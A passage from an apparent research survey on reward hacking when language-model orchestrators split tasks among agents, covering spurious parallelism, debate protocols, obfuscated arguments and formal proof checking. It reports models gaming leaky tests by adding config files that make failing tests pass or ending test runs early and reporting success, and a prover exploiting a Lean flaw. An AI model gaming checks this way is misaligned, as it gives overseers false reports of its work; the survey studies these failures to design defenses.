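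One of the Kimi Team's published examples shows how hard it would be to tell useful delegation from delegation done only for reward by looking at the subtask alone. The orchestrator has to build a web page about 24 hours of video game footage in 32 files. It starts 32 agents and gives each one a file to analyze, which is clearly a useful division of work. Later it starts nine more agents to cut short clips from the footage. The assignment shown for one of them already contains the complete command for cutting the clip, so the agent has little to do except run it. These agents served a purpose because the page needed the clips, but a reward for starting agents and finishing subtasks would be just as high if nobody had needed them.

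The table uses invented scores between 0 and 1 to show how the rewards might compare if the unnecessary agents neither help nor harm the result.

| Strategy | Starting agents | Finish rate | Result | Total if both weights are 0.2 | Total if both are 0.02 | Total if both are 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Divide the work among a few agents | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
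| Start many agents with impossible subtasks | 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Start many agents with trivial subtasks | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

With the larger weights, the finish rate makes impossible subtasks score well below a useful division of work, but trivial subtasks score highest. The useful division scores highest when the weights are small. Gradually reducing the weights of the two rewards therefore does more to discourage trivial subtasks than the finish rate does.

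Fading the weights has limits too. When they reach zero, starting many trivial agents earns as much as working alone, so an orchestrator that learned this habit early has no incentive to drop it unless extra agents lower its reward. The orchestrator also has to discover the useful division while trivial subtasks still earn more. If the weights fall before it learns to delegate well, serial collapse can return. The survey found no principled way to choose the schedule and suggests tying it to measured progress in training rather than to the number of training steps.

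### Counting the slowest agent

The Kimi Team also limits how long the orchestrator can take, measured in critical steps. An attempt consists of a series of stages. In each stage *t*, the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or starts a group of agents that work in parallel, and the next stage begins when the slowest agent has finished:

$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(m_t + \max_i a_{i,t}\bigr)$$

*C* is the number of critical steps over all *T* stages, *m*<sub>*t*</sub> is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage *t* (usually one), and *a*<sub>*i*,*t*</sub> is the number agent *i* takes in that stage. The table applies this formula to a job that needs 24 steps of work, not counting any later step to combine the answers.

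| How the orchestrator assigns the work | Critical steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| It does everything itself | 24 | 24 |
| Four agents take 6 steps each | 1 + 6 = 7 | 25 |
| Four agents take 12, 4, 4 and 4 steps | 1 + 12 = 13 | 25 |
| One agent takes all 24 steps while three are idle | 1 + 24 = 25 | 25 |
| Four agents take 6 steps each, and 20 others take 5 steps each on trivial subtasks | 1 + 6 = 7 | 125 |

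Handing the whole job to one agent is slower than not delegating at all, and starting idle agents beside it doesn't help. As the Kimi Team explains in its announcement of the model, more subtasks help only if they shorten the critical path, the chain of steps that determines the total time. But unnecessary agents don't add to the total time as long as they finish before the slowest useful one. In the last row of the table, they increase total work fivefold, but the number of critical steps stays the same because it measures only time.

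The limit could still be the strongest defence, because it makes the final result depend on dividing the work. The Kimi Team trained on tasks that are hard to complete sequentially within the budget, such as searching many independent sources or reading a large collection of documents. The prompts didn't tell the orchestrator to delegate. If the limit in the example were 10 critical steps, an orchestrator that worked alone or gave everything to a single agent would run out of time. Only an even division would succeed, so the reward for the result would still encourage it after the other two rewards had faded. An orchestrator that rarely tried delegating would still need those two rewards early in training.

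### Results without an ablation

The trained orchestrator did better with agents than Kimi K2.5 did alone. BrowseComp tests difficult web research, and WideSearch tests collecting many separate facts.

| Test | Single agent | Orchestrator with agents |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| The Kimi Team's internal tests | 41.6% | 58.3% |

Much of the BrowseComp gain may come from avoiding overlong histories. A single agent that discarded its history whenever it grew too long scored 74.9%, only 3.5 points below the orchestrator. The orchestrator could also do much more work, since each agent could make up to 100 tool calls. The next-largest gain is on internal tests that the Kimi Team designed to suit parallel work.

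The timing results are better evidence that the agents did useful work. On WideSearch, the orchestrator reached the same scores 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, and the speedup grew with the target score. Agents with trivial subtasks couldn't have produced this speedup, although some may have run alongside the useful agents.

During training, accuracy and the number of agents working in parallel both rose smoothly. We would expect both to rise if the orchestrator was learning to delegate well, but the number of agents would also rise if it was only collecting the reward for starting them. To tell which happened, we would need to know whether it kept delegating after the weights reached zero, and the Kimi Team's report doesn't give the schedule for the weights. The report also contains no ablation that removes either auxiliary reward, so we can't tell how much each one contributed,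 or whether the choice of tasks and the limit on critical steps would have been enough without them.

### A capped reward for speed

*ThreadWeaver* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewards parallel work in a single model that can split its own reasoning into several threads. The model writes a short outline for each thread, works through the threads independently and at the same time, and then continues from all of them. The same model splits the problem, solves the parts and recombines the results, and training updates it in all three roles.

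A correct answer earns 1, plus a bonus for parallel work:

$$\min\left(0.5\left(1 - \frac{L_{\text{longest}}}{L_{\text{total}}}\right),\; 0.2\right)$$

*L*<sub>total</sub> is the number of tokens in the whole solution. *L*<sub>longest</sub> is the number of tokens on its longest path, which determines how long the solution takes if all threads run at once. A wrong answer earns no reward, however parallel the work was.

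The model could increase this bonus without becoming faster. Suppose a solution has 10,000 tokens in a single sequence, so the bonus is 0. If the model adds 5,000 tokens of useless threads that run in parallel with the real work, the longest path is still 10,000 tokens, but the total rises to 15,000 and the bonus to about 0.17. The cap stops the bonus from growing once the total is about 1.67 times the longest path.

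Lian and colleagues looked for redundant threads and found no clear evidence of them. They credit three features of their training:

- Before reinforcement learning, the model had learned from examples of sensible splits.
- Each solution could have at most 40,000 tokens in total, which made large numbers of trivial threads impractical.
- The bonus was small compared with the reward for a correct answer.

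The trained model averaged 71.9% accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems, compared with 72.2% for a model trained to reason in a single sequence. Its longest path averaged 13,200 tokens instead of 15,100, so the threads saved time.

But another comparison in the paper looks a lot like spurious parallelism. Lian and colleagues trained one version with the standard advantage formula and another that only subtracts the mean. These are the results on AIME24, a set of competition problems:

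| Advantage formula | Accuracy | Total tokens | Longest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation | 74.8% | 30,100 | 18,700 |
| Subtract the mean only | 79.9% | 21,100 | 16,900 |

Based on these averages, the first version would earn a bonus of about 0.19, just below the cap, and the second about 0.10. So the version with the larger bonus for parallelism was both slower and less accurate. Lian and colleagues describe this as optimizing speed at the expense of correctness and don't call it reward hacking. The averages also don't show what the extra threads contained, so the threads may have been real but inefficient attempts at the problem.

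Suppose four attempts are all correct and earn bonuses of 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.20. The standard formula gives the last one an advantage of about +1.73, the same as it would give the only correct answer among four attempts. A small difference in the bonus then matters as much as getting the problem right. If the formula only subtracts the mean, without dividing by the standard deviation, the attempt with the larger bonus gets an advantage of about +0.11, compared with +0.75 for the only correct answer.

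Dividing by the standard deviation also affects fading. In groups where every attempt gets the same result, only the auxiliary rewards differ, so cutting their weights to a tenth has no effect. The division scales the smaller differences back up until the weights reach exactly zero. Kimi K2.5's algorithm only subtracts the mean, so its auxiliary rewards lose influence as they fade.

### More agents without more time saved

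Developers can't rely on the number of agents to tell whether delegation is working. In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 tasks, such as downloading sets of files and finding the cause of a software failure. They prompted the models but didn't train them for the tests. The orchestrators couldn't use tools or answer the tasks themselves, which ruled out the usual form of serial collapse.

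Gao, Jin and colleagues measured the average number of agents running at once and the time gain, which is the combined duration of all model and tool calls divided by the task's actual duration. Kimi K2.5 ran the most agents at once, but its time gain was no higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest time gain with only a moderate number of agents. They conclude that the structure of the work matters more than the number of agents, and that good orchestrators avoid unnecessary waiting and repeated work.

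The reward Kimi K2.5 received in training for starting agents may explain its result. This is uncertain because Qwen3.5-397B also ran far more agents than most of the other models, and Kimi K2.5 was working with different agents and tools from those in its own training.

The time gain has the same weakness as ThreadWeaver's bonus. If four agents each spend six minutes on identical work, their combined time is 24 minutes and the actual time is six, so the gain is about 4 even though they saved no time. Comparing with a real single-agent run avoids this problem. In ThreadWeaver, the total on AIME24 was 1.25 times the longest path, but the model was only 1.14 times faster than the one that reasoned in a single sequence.

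A fair comparison should also give the single agent the same budget. Gao, Jin and colleagues did this with Claude Haiku 4.5 on four types of task. In writing long documents, Haiku scored 40.50 as an orchestrator and 31.25 when it worked alone and could keep revising until it had used as much budget as the whole group of agents. Orchestration also scored higher on two of the other three types. Delegation can therefore improve results more than giving a single agent the same extra compute, although some of the benefit may have come from the other models that Haiku could choose as agents.

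### Whether more rewards mean more gaming

Spurious parallelism is the first of five kinds of reward hacking in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*. The others are:

- free-riding, when an agent does almost nothing but receives the same reward as the rest of its team;
- padding messages, when a grader scores what agents write to each other;
- making unnecessary tool calls, when each successful call earns a reward;
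- verifier collusion, when a grader from the same model family drifts together with the model it grades, so its scores stop being informative.

Padding messages works the same way as padding a list of subtasks. The survey describes systems that make the reward for tool calls depend on whether the whole task succeeds, as ThreadWeaver does with its speed bonus.

The survey also proposes that a reward with more terms gives a model more ways to exploit it. If the reward combines the final result with scores for steps, tool calls and a judge's opinion, the model can raise its reward through any of the four, but only the final result is checked against a known correct answer. The survey cites as suggestive evidence that methods with many reward terms typically report smaller improvements over their baselines than methods with few. But these methods use different tasks and baselines, and the survey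 presents the idea as an untested hypothesis. Developers may also add reward terms mainly when a task is hard to learn, which would produce the same pattern even if no model exploited its reward.

The examples in this section suggest that the weight and design of reward terms matter more than their number. Lian and colleagues used the same two rewards in both versions of their training, and the result depended on how the algorithm scaled them.

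### Sending subtasks to a solver that cheats

An orchestrator that can choose between solvers may also favor one that cheats. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), the cheating solvers were coding models that had learned to game leaky tests, which a program can pass without solving the problem. One usually added a configuration file that made failing tests count as passed. Another usually ended the test run early and reported success.

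For each task, an orchestrator chose one of four coders, one of which cheated. The researchers asked the orchestrator to get tasks solved correctly at a low computing cost. It could see each coder's size, cost, earlier programs and record on the leaky tests. For comparison, the researchers replaced the cheating coder with a version that had not learned to cheat, but kept its name and the information about its size and cost the same.

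Several orchestrators chose the coder more often when it cheated, most likely because it had a better test record. They did so even when they had no information about size or cost, so they didn't choose it simply because it looked cheap. Nobody had trained these orchestrators for the task, so this was a mistake in judging the coders, not reward hacking by the orchestrators.

Training could turn this preference for the cheating coder into reward hacking. If the orchestrator's reward came from the same leaky tests, subtasks sent to that coder would be more likely to earn reward, and training would strengthen the preference. Freezing the solvers would not help, because the coder would still cheat. Rewarding finished subtasks would not help either, because the coder's subtasks would appear to be finished. Developers would need to check at least some of the programs with stricter tests. Hu and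 colleagues did this by calling each program directly and comparing its outputs with the expected ones.

A decomposer that has learned to cheat can also lead another model to cheat through its instructions. When one of the cheating coders served as the planner, Llama-3.3-70B produced confirmed cheats on 16.0% of problems with a single attempt, and on 40.9% when both models could revise their work after seeing the test results. It produced none with an honest planner.

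Having a separate model review the code blocked most of the cheating programs. But most reviewers let more of them through when they could see that a program had passed the leaky tests, so developers should probably hide that result from the reviewer. The strictest reviewers also rejected some programs that solved the problem.

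## Subtasks that all pass while the whole is wrong

The final answer can be wrong even if every subtask answer is correct, because the subtasks may leave out part of the problem. Subtask scores may not reveal the omission, which matters most when developers have no reference answer for the whole problem.

A gap in the subtasks is reward hacking when training makes such gaps more common because the subtasks are easier to pass with the hard part left out. A gap by itself isn't enough, since anyone can overlook a case.

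### Four kinds of gap

A split can leave out a case. Suppose the task is to prove the false claim that the square of every whole number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. One subtask correctly proves this for numbers that leave a remainder of 1, such as 4 (4² = 16), and another correctly proves it for numbers that leave a remainder of 2, such as 5 (5² = 25). But no subtask covers the multiples of 3, and 3² = 9 leaves no remainder.

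A split can also replace the question with a weaker one. To show that a program sorts any non-empty list, a decomposer might ask for two proofs: that no item in the output is smaller than the one before it, and that the output has as many items as the input. Both are true of this program:

```python
def sort_list(items):
    return [min(items)] * len(items)
```

Given [3, 1, 2], the function returns [1, 1, 1]. The decomposer should have included a check that the output has the same items as the input, but it included only a check on the number of items.

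Solvers can make incompatible assumptions. If two solvers each add up the multiples of 3 in one half of the range from 100 to 200, both may reasonably include 150. They report 2,142 and 2,958, which are correct for the ranges they used. The total is 5,100 instead of 4,950 because both sums include 150.

Finally, the decomposer can leave all the difficulty to the recomposer. To find the shortest round trip through 20 cities, it could write 190 subtasks that each ask for the distance between two cities. The solvers answer all of them correctly, but the recomposer still has to choose among about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes. If nobody grades that choice, a poor route doesn't lower the decomposer's score.

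The obvious defence is to also grade whether the final answer would follow if all the subtask answers were right. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, added a similar check to their experiments on debate, in which two debaters defend opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. The debaters support their answers with smaller claims, and the debate moves to one of those claims, then to a still smaller one, until the judge can decide. Some debaters made claims that were each correct but misleading together, so Barnes and Christiano let the opponent dispute whether the claims supported the answer.

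They also devised cross-examination, a defence against shifting assumptions. The opponent can question a saved copy of the debater that hasn't been shown which part of the argument the debate has moved to. In the example of the two halves, the opponent could ask a saved copy of the decomposer which half contains 150, then compare its answer with what each solver did.

### People judging one step at a time

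In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested how well people judge an argument when each person sees only a piece of it. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using subclaims and short quotes from the review. A second expert added quotes as rebuttals.

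The judges had not read the review. Some saw one subclaim with its quotes and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. At least four people judged each step. The method accepted a claim only if all its steps passed, which is like scoring a split by its weakest subtask.

Ought collected 2,722 judgements. For comparison, some judges saw the claim alone or with only a few quotes.

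| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| The claim with quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
| Subclaims and quotes, one step per judge | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

Ought chose the passing marks separately for each row after seeing the judgements, which may be why the last row looks safe, if overcautious. A simpler rule passes a step if roughly three quarters of its judges think it more likely true than false. Under that rule, step-by-step judging accepted 9 of the 25 false claims and rejected 12 of the 24 true ones.

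In eight of those nine failures, the judges overlooked missing evidence. One false claim, in simplified form, was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the review emphasizes the film's political statements, criticism of Chinese Communism and politically charged reception, and that the reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban. None of them establishes that the reviewer was glad about the political statement in particular. The reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The sorting program had the same kind of gap, and the judges missed this one even though their task was to decide whether the conclusion followed.

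The rebuttals didn't help because they could contain only quotes, and no quote can show that something is missing. Ought suggested allowing claims in rebuttals and making each step simpler, but had not yet tested either change.

The experiment was small, judges often disagreed about the same step, and Ought's own staff wrote the claims and the arguments. It also didn't show that two levels of argument work better than one. But the experts had only one attempt at each argument. A decomposer in training would make thousands of attempts and learn from those that got past the judges, so the gaps in its arguments would probably be harder to spot.

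### Errors that build up in book summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used step-by-step grading to train a version of GPT-3. A fixed program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarized each passage, then summarized groups of 10 to 13 of these summaries, and continued until one summary covered the whole book.

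Raters compared pairs of summaries, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the raters' choices. The raters judged each summary only against the text it summarized, which at the upper levels consisted of other summaries. No reward passed from one summary to another, so this was a form of myopic training. Judging summaries this way saved a great deal of work, because reading and summarizing a whole book took a person more than 13 hours, over 50 times as long as one of the small tasks.

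Wu and colleagues tested the model on 40 popular books from 2020, which two people read in full. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7 and over 15% scored 5, but on average they scored well below human summaries. Scores for whole books were also significantly lower than those for any of the smaller tasks, which the researchers attribute to errors that accumulate from level to level.

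One of their examples shows how an error can go uncorrected. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model had only the passage and wrote that it was a request for "her hand in marriage". A person who saw only that passage would have little reason to object. At the next level, a summary that repeated this error would be faithful to its input and could deserve full marks.

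A model can be right to leave out a detail at every step and still produce a bad final result. If a novel builds up love or resentment through many small details, each one may be too minor to include in a chapter summary, so the book summary omits the theme. People also reported that one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

These were ordinary errors rather than reward hacking by a decomposer, since a fixed program did the splitting. The scores are out of date, because current models can read a whole novel at once. But however capable the model is, people who grade an answer only against its immediate input will accept one that is faithful to a faulty input.

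Wu and colleagues considered letting people consult the original book, which could have exposed some of these errors. They decided against it partly because their model's context window was only 2,048 tokens. More training at the upper levels did not reliably help either. The last large model they trained on all levels was noticeably worse than the one before it, for reasons they could not identify. They did find that people agreed less about which summary was better when the input was less coherent, so grading was less reliable where errors had already built up.

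### Flaws that nobody can locate

Access to the original material helps only if somebody can find the mistake. In their debates about physics questions, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often write an argument with a fatal flaw that was very hard to locate. They called these obfuscated arguments. The problem arises under the following conditions:

1. The conclusion is wrong, and both debaters know it.
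2. Only a few steps are flawed, but they are enough to make the argument invalid.
3. The argument is so long that random checks will probably miss the flaws.
4. Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest one can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.
5. Some correct arguments are just as long and would fail just as completely if a few steps were wrong. A dishonest opponent can say the same thing about them.
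6. The honest debater can't convince the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one.

In both cases, the judge then sees a long argument, one debater who trusts it, and another who insists that there is a mistake somewhere, so a judge who accepts the correct argument has no basis for rejecting the obfuscated one.

Checking a few steps at random will usually miss an error if few steps are wrong. If 1 of 100 steps is wrong, a judge who checks 5 finds it 5% of the time and would have to check 50 for an even chance. If 20 of the 100 are wrong, checking 5 finds at least one of them 68% of the time.

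Scoring every step doesn't solve the problem either, because two arguments can have identical step scores but different chances of being entirely correct. If exactly one step in a 100-step argument is wrong and nobody knows which, each step should be scored as 99% likely to be correct, even though the argument is certain to contain a mistake. In another 100-step argument, each step might also be 99% likely to be correct, but with errors that occur independently. That argument has a 37% chance of containing no mistakes (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

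A simple example is an argument that the 617-digit number RSA-2048 is prime. A quick test shows that it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without knowing something about the factors. Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than checking the proof behind the test. They found no such difference to point to in the physics debates. The honest arguments there were also long, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single step.

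Their example from formal logic shows that even the author of an argument may not know where it fails. Let *F* be a false claim. The author picks a statement *A* that is about as likely to be true as false, and argues that *A* is true and that *A* implies *F*. If *A* is false, the mistake is in saying that it is true. If *A* is true, the mistake is in saying that it implies *F*. The author then defends each half in the same way, using two more uncertain statements, *B* and *C*. This produces four steps, exactly one of which is false:

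| Step | When it is the false one |
|---|---|
| *B* implies *A* | *A* is false and *B* is true |
| (*B* implies *A*) implies *A* | *A* and *B* are both false |
| *C* implies (*A* implies *F*) | *A* and *C* are both true |
| (*C* implies (*A* implies *F*)) implies (*A* implies *F*) | *A* is true and *C* is false |

Each step has a one in four chance of being the false one. The number of steps doubles each time the author repeats this, so after ten rounds there are 1,024 steps, and each has less than a 0.1% chance of being false.

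A decomposer could produce the same kind of tree. The discussion under *Debate update* applies the problem to iterated amplification, where the equivalent is a split that includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer. It isn't always possible to tell such a split from a good one without working through the whole tree. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if it is short enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it invalid. Their debaters were people, so the experiments don't show how readily training would lead a model to argue this way.

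### Making the decomposer find the error

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) try to remove the reward for obfuscation by changing who has to find the mistake. In their protocol, the decomposer is a model called the prover, which answers a yes-or-no question and splits its answer into subclaims. A second model, the estimator, only estimates how likely each claim is to be true and doesn't have to find a flaw. The prover earns reward by showing that an estimate is wrong.

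A debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes. The prover earns a small initial reward, which is larger on average if the estimator agrees with it.
2. The prover says whether the estimate for the current claim is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each combination of true and false subclaims.
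4. The protocol draws one combination at random using these probabilities, works out whether it makes the current claim true, and compares the result with the earlier estimate.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.
6. At the lowest level, a human judgement takes the place of the estimator's probabilities.

The prover's reward in round *k* is

$$r_k = \rho^{-k}\, a_k\,(v_k - p_k)$$

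where *p*<sub>*k*</sub> is the earlier estimate and *v*<sub>*k*</sub> is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it doesn't. The prover's verdict *a*<sub>*k*</sub> is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The rounds count down to 0, and ρ is a number above 1, so later rounds carry more weight. In each round, the estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

Consider again the argument with one flaw among 100 steps. The estimator can say that exactly one step is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the one. This gives every step a probability of 99% and the conclusion a probability of 0%, and these estimates are consistent with each other. The prover now has to pick a step and say how the estimate is wrong. If it picks one at random and says that 99% is too low, it gains 0.01 if the step is correct and loses 0.99 if the step is false. On average, it earns

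$$0.99 \times 0.01 - 0.01 \times 0.99 = 0$$

before weighting. Saying that 99% is too high also earns 0 on average. The prover could profit only by knowing where the flaw is, and in an obfuscated argument it doesn't.

An honest prover that knows the answers can gain from a dishonest estimator. If the estimator gives a true claim a probability of only 30%, the prover challenges this as too low. The estimator can then either give accurate estimates for the subclaims, which will contradict the 30%, or underrate a subclaim too. If it underrates one, the prover picks the subclaim with the worst estimate and continues, if necessary down to the human judgement. Later rounds carry more weight, so the prover's eventual gain makes up for any earlier losses.

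### The stability assumption

This works only if small errors in the subclaims can't combine into a large error in the conclusion. Otherwise, the estimator could be badly wrong about a claim while being only slightly wrong about each of its subclaims. The theorem behind the protocol therefore assumes that an honest prover can find a stable split. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε,

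$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. If two thirds of the studies did, a quarter of those would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, which makes ρ equal to 4. If each positive study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion changes at most 20% of the time. By the same reasoning, ρ would be 2 if all the studies agreed. It would be 100 for a proof with 100 necessary steps, since a 1% chance of error in each step could make the proof fail every time.

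The theorem gives two guarantees for a debate with *d* levels of splitting:

- An honest prover with a stable split whose subclaims it can answer earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average, whatever the estimator does.
- For any prover, there is an estimator that limits its average reward to the share of questions it answers correctly, times 1/ρ^(*d*+1), plus a small error term.

If ρ is 2 and there are three levels, the honest prover earns at least 1/16, or 0.0625. A prover that is right on only 60% of questions can be limited to about 0.0375, so training should favor correct answers.

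The second guarantee doesn't depend on stability. If the prover has a correct answer but only an unstable argument for it, the protocol rejects the argument. The protocol therefore loses some true answers in order to avoid rewarding false ones.

The current version of the theorem dates from July 2026. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who later joined as co-authors, found and fixed an error in the original proof. The definition of stability now uses each subclaim's overall probability instead of its probability given the other subclaims.

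### Objections to the protocol

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) explained the original version to other researchers. In the discussion that followed, Barnes praised the technical work but said the protocol does not solve the examples that first led her to describe the problem. She objected that the stability assumption excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. The corrected definition allows such arguments in principle, but the honest prover's guaranteed reward shrinks to one part in 100 million when there are three levels and each split has 100 necessary subclaims.

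How much this matters depends on how often true answers have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving proved for the original version that stable arguments exist when enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. But a judge may not be able to tell whether the evidence is independent. Ten studies that rely on the same faulty data, for example, are little better than one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a proof checker verify mathematical claims and using their protocol for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. Barnes thought it plausible that her general recipe for writing obfuscated arguments doesn't work for every claim. If so, the problem may be rarer than she first feared.

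Another difficulty is the amount of computation the estimator needs. In the theorem, this is comparable to the prover's computation, but the bound includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims. With 10 subclaims per split, this factor is about a billion, so each split must have few subclaims. The proof also uses the correct answers to construct the estimator, so it shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training would find it.

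The estimator also has to know roughly what the prover knows. In the same discussion, a reader asked what happens if only the prover knows where a flaw is. Irving replied that the theorem assumes both models can use the same heuristics, and that a much stronger prover could make arguments the estimator can't defend against. Another reader asked about people who systematically overrate claims that sound positive. Irving agreed that such biases are a big problem, but thought other protocols might withstand some of them.

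### Training tests

Ordinary debate has had some success in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind's alignment team trained models on math problems with rewards from a language-model judge. When they trained a single model, the judge's scores kept rising while the model's accuracy peaked early, then fell. When two models argued against each other in front of the judge, accuracy rose along with the scores. This is good evidence that an opponent can make a judge harder to exploit, but the debate had no estimator to assign probabilities to subclaims.

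In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they describe as the first training test of prover-estimator debate. Their models answered multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words. The prover and the estimator both started as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, and larger commercial models stood in for the human judge. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's verdicts, and the prover to find claims that the estimator had misjudged.

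Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the prover's reward remained mostly negative. The prover also barely changed from its starting point, which is unsurprising because Guan and Hou updated it at most 20 times in the main run, once every five iterations. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, although the larger one trained for four days. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator's probabilities were all close to 50%.

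Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what reinforcement learning can find. They may be right, but small models, few updates and an unreliable judge could explain the failure equally well. They also report in their abstract that the models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, which is hard to reconcile with a prover that barely changed. Their debates were shallow and they did not measure obfuscation, so the experiment can't show whether the protocol prevents it.

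## Subtasks whose combination a proof checker verifies

In formal mathematics, a program can check whether correct answers to the subtasks combine into a correct answer to the whole problem. If a decomposer splits a theorem into lemmas, the proof checker for a language such as Lean or Isabelle accepts the result only when every lemma has a proof and the lemmas together imply the theorem.

### A theorem in three lemmas

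One of the gaps in the previous section came from a false claim, that the square of every whole number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. The true version is that the remainder is 0 or 1. In Lean, a decomposer could split it like this:

```lean
lemma case0 (n : ℕ) (h : n % 3 = 0) : n^2 % 3 = 0 := by sorry
lemma case1 (n : ℕ) (h : n % 3 = 1) : n^2 % 3 = 1 := by sorry
lemma case2 (n : ℕ) (h : n % 3 = 2) : n^2 % 3 = 1 := by sorry

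theorem squares (n : ℕ) : n^2 % 3 = 0 ∨ n^2 % 3 = 1 := by
  have h : n % 3 = 0 ∨ n % 3 = 1 ∨ n % 3 = 2 := by omega
  rcases h with h | h | h
  · exact Or.inl (case0 n h)
  · exact Or.inr (case1 n h)
  · exact Or.inr (case2 n h)
```

Here `n % 3` is the remainder when `n` is divided by 3, and `∨` means "or". Lean accepts `sorry` in place of a missing proof but warns that the proof is incomplete. This lets developers check that the three lemmas imply the theorem before any solver has proved the lemmas. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) lists Hilbert, Mechanic and Aristotle as systems that split goals this way.

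If the decomposer leaves out `case0`, Lean rejects the theorem because nothing covers the multiples of 3. Two solvers can't make incompatible assumptions either, because each lemma states its assumptions. A long argument with one flaw also fails, even if no person could find it.

| Split | Do the lemmas imply the theorem? | Can a solver prove the lemmas? |
|---|---|---|
| The three cases | Yes | Yes |
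| Only remainders 1 and 2 | No | Yes |
| One lemma: every square leaves a remainder of 1 | Yes | No, it is false |
| One lemma that restates the theorem | Yes | Only by proving the whole theorem |
| The three cases, plus 2 + 2 = 4 | Yes | Yes |

Lean accepts the last two splits. One only restates the problem, which leaves all the work to the solver. The other includes the lemma 2 + 2 = 4, which would earn credit under any reward that counts proved lemmas.

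Lean also doesn't check whether a formal theorem means what its author intended. If the author mistakenly adds the assumption `n % 3 = 3`, which no number satisfies, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion. The faulty sorting function that returned copies of the smallest item would pass if the theorem required only an ordered list of the right length.

The checker must also be sound. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) reports that a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 exploited a flaw in Lean 4.9.0.

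### Credit for lemmas when the theorem fails

*Formal Theorem Proving by Rewarding LLMs to Decompose Proofs Hierarchically* (Dong, Mahankali and Ma, 2024) describes an early training run that rewarded lemmas. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote Isabelle proofs in which it could propose new lemmas, then tried to prove each lemma separately. The paper calls a proof locally correct if the checker accepts it assuming its lemmas are true, and globally correct if the lemmas also have correct proofs.

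When the model fails to prove a theorem because one lemma is left unproved, it still trains on the lemmas it did prove, so it can learn from theorems that are too hard for it.

This seems to invite a flood of easy lemmas, but the credit for proving a lemma goes to the text of that proof. The text that proposes the lemma belongs to the theorem's proof, which has no weight in training unless it is locally correct. If it is, its weight is

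$$w = \gamma^{h} \prod_{i=1}^{k} V(l_i)$$

where *h* is the length of the proof, γ is a number below 1, and *V*(*l*<sub>*i*</sub>) is a second model's estimate of the chance that the prover can prove lemma *i*. An extra lemma can't raise the product, so padding doesn't pay.

Restating the theorem can still earn a higher weight than splitting it honestly. Suppose the theorem has an estimated 0.4 chance of being proved, and an honest split has three lemmas with chances of 0.7 each. Before the length factor, the honest split has a weight of 0.7³ ≈ 0.34 and the restatement has a weight of 0.4. The restatement also needs a shorter proof.

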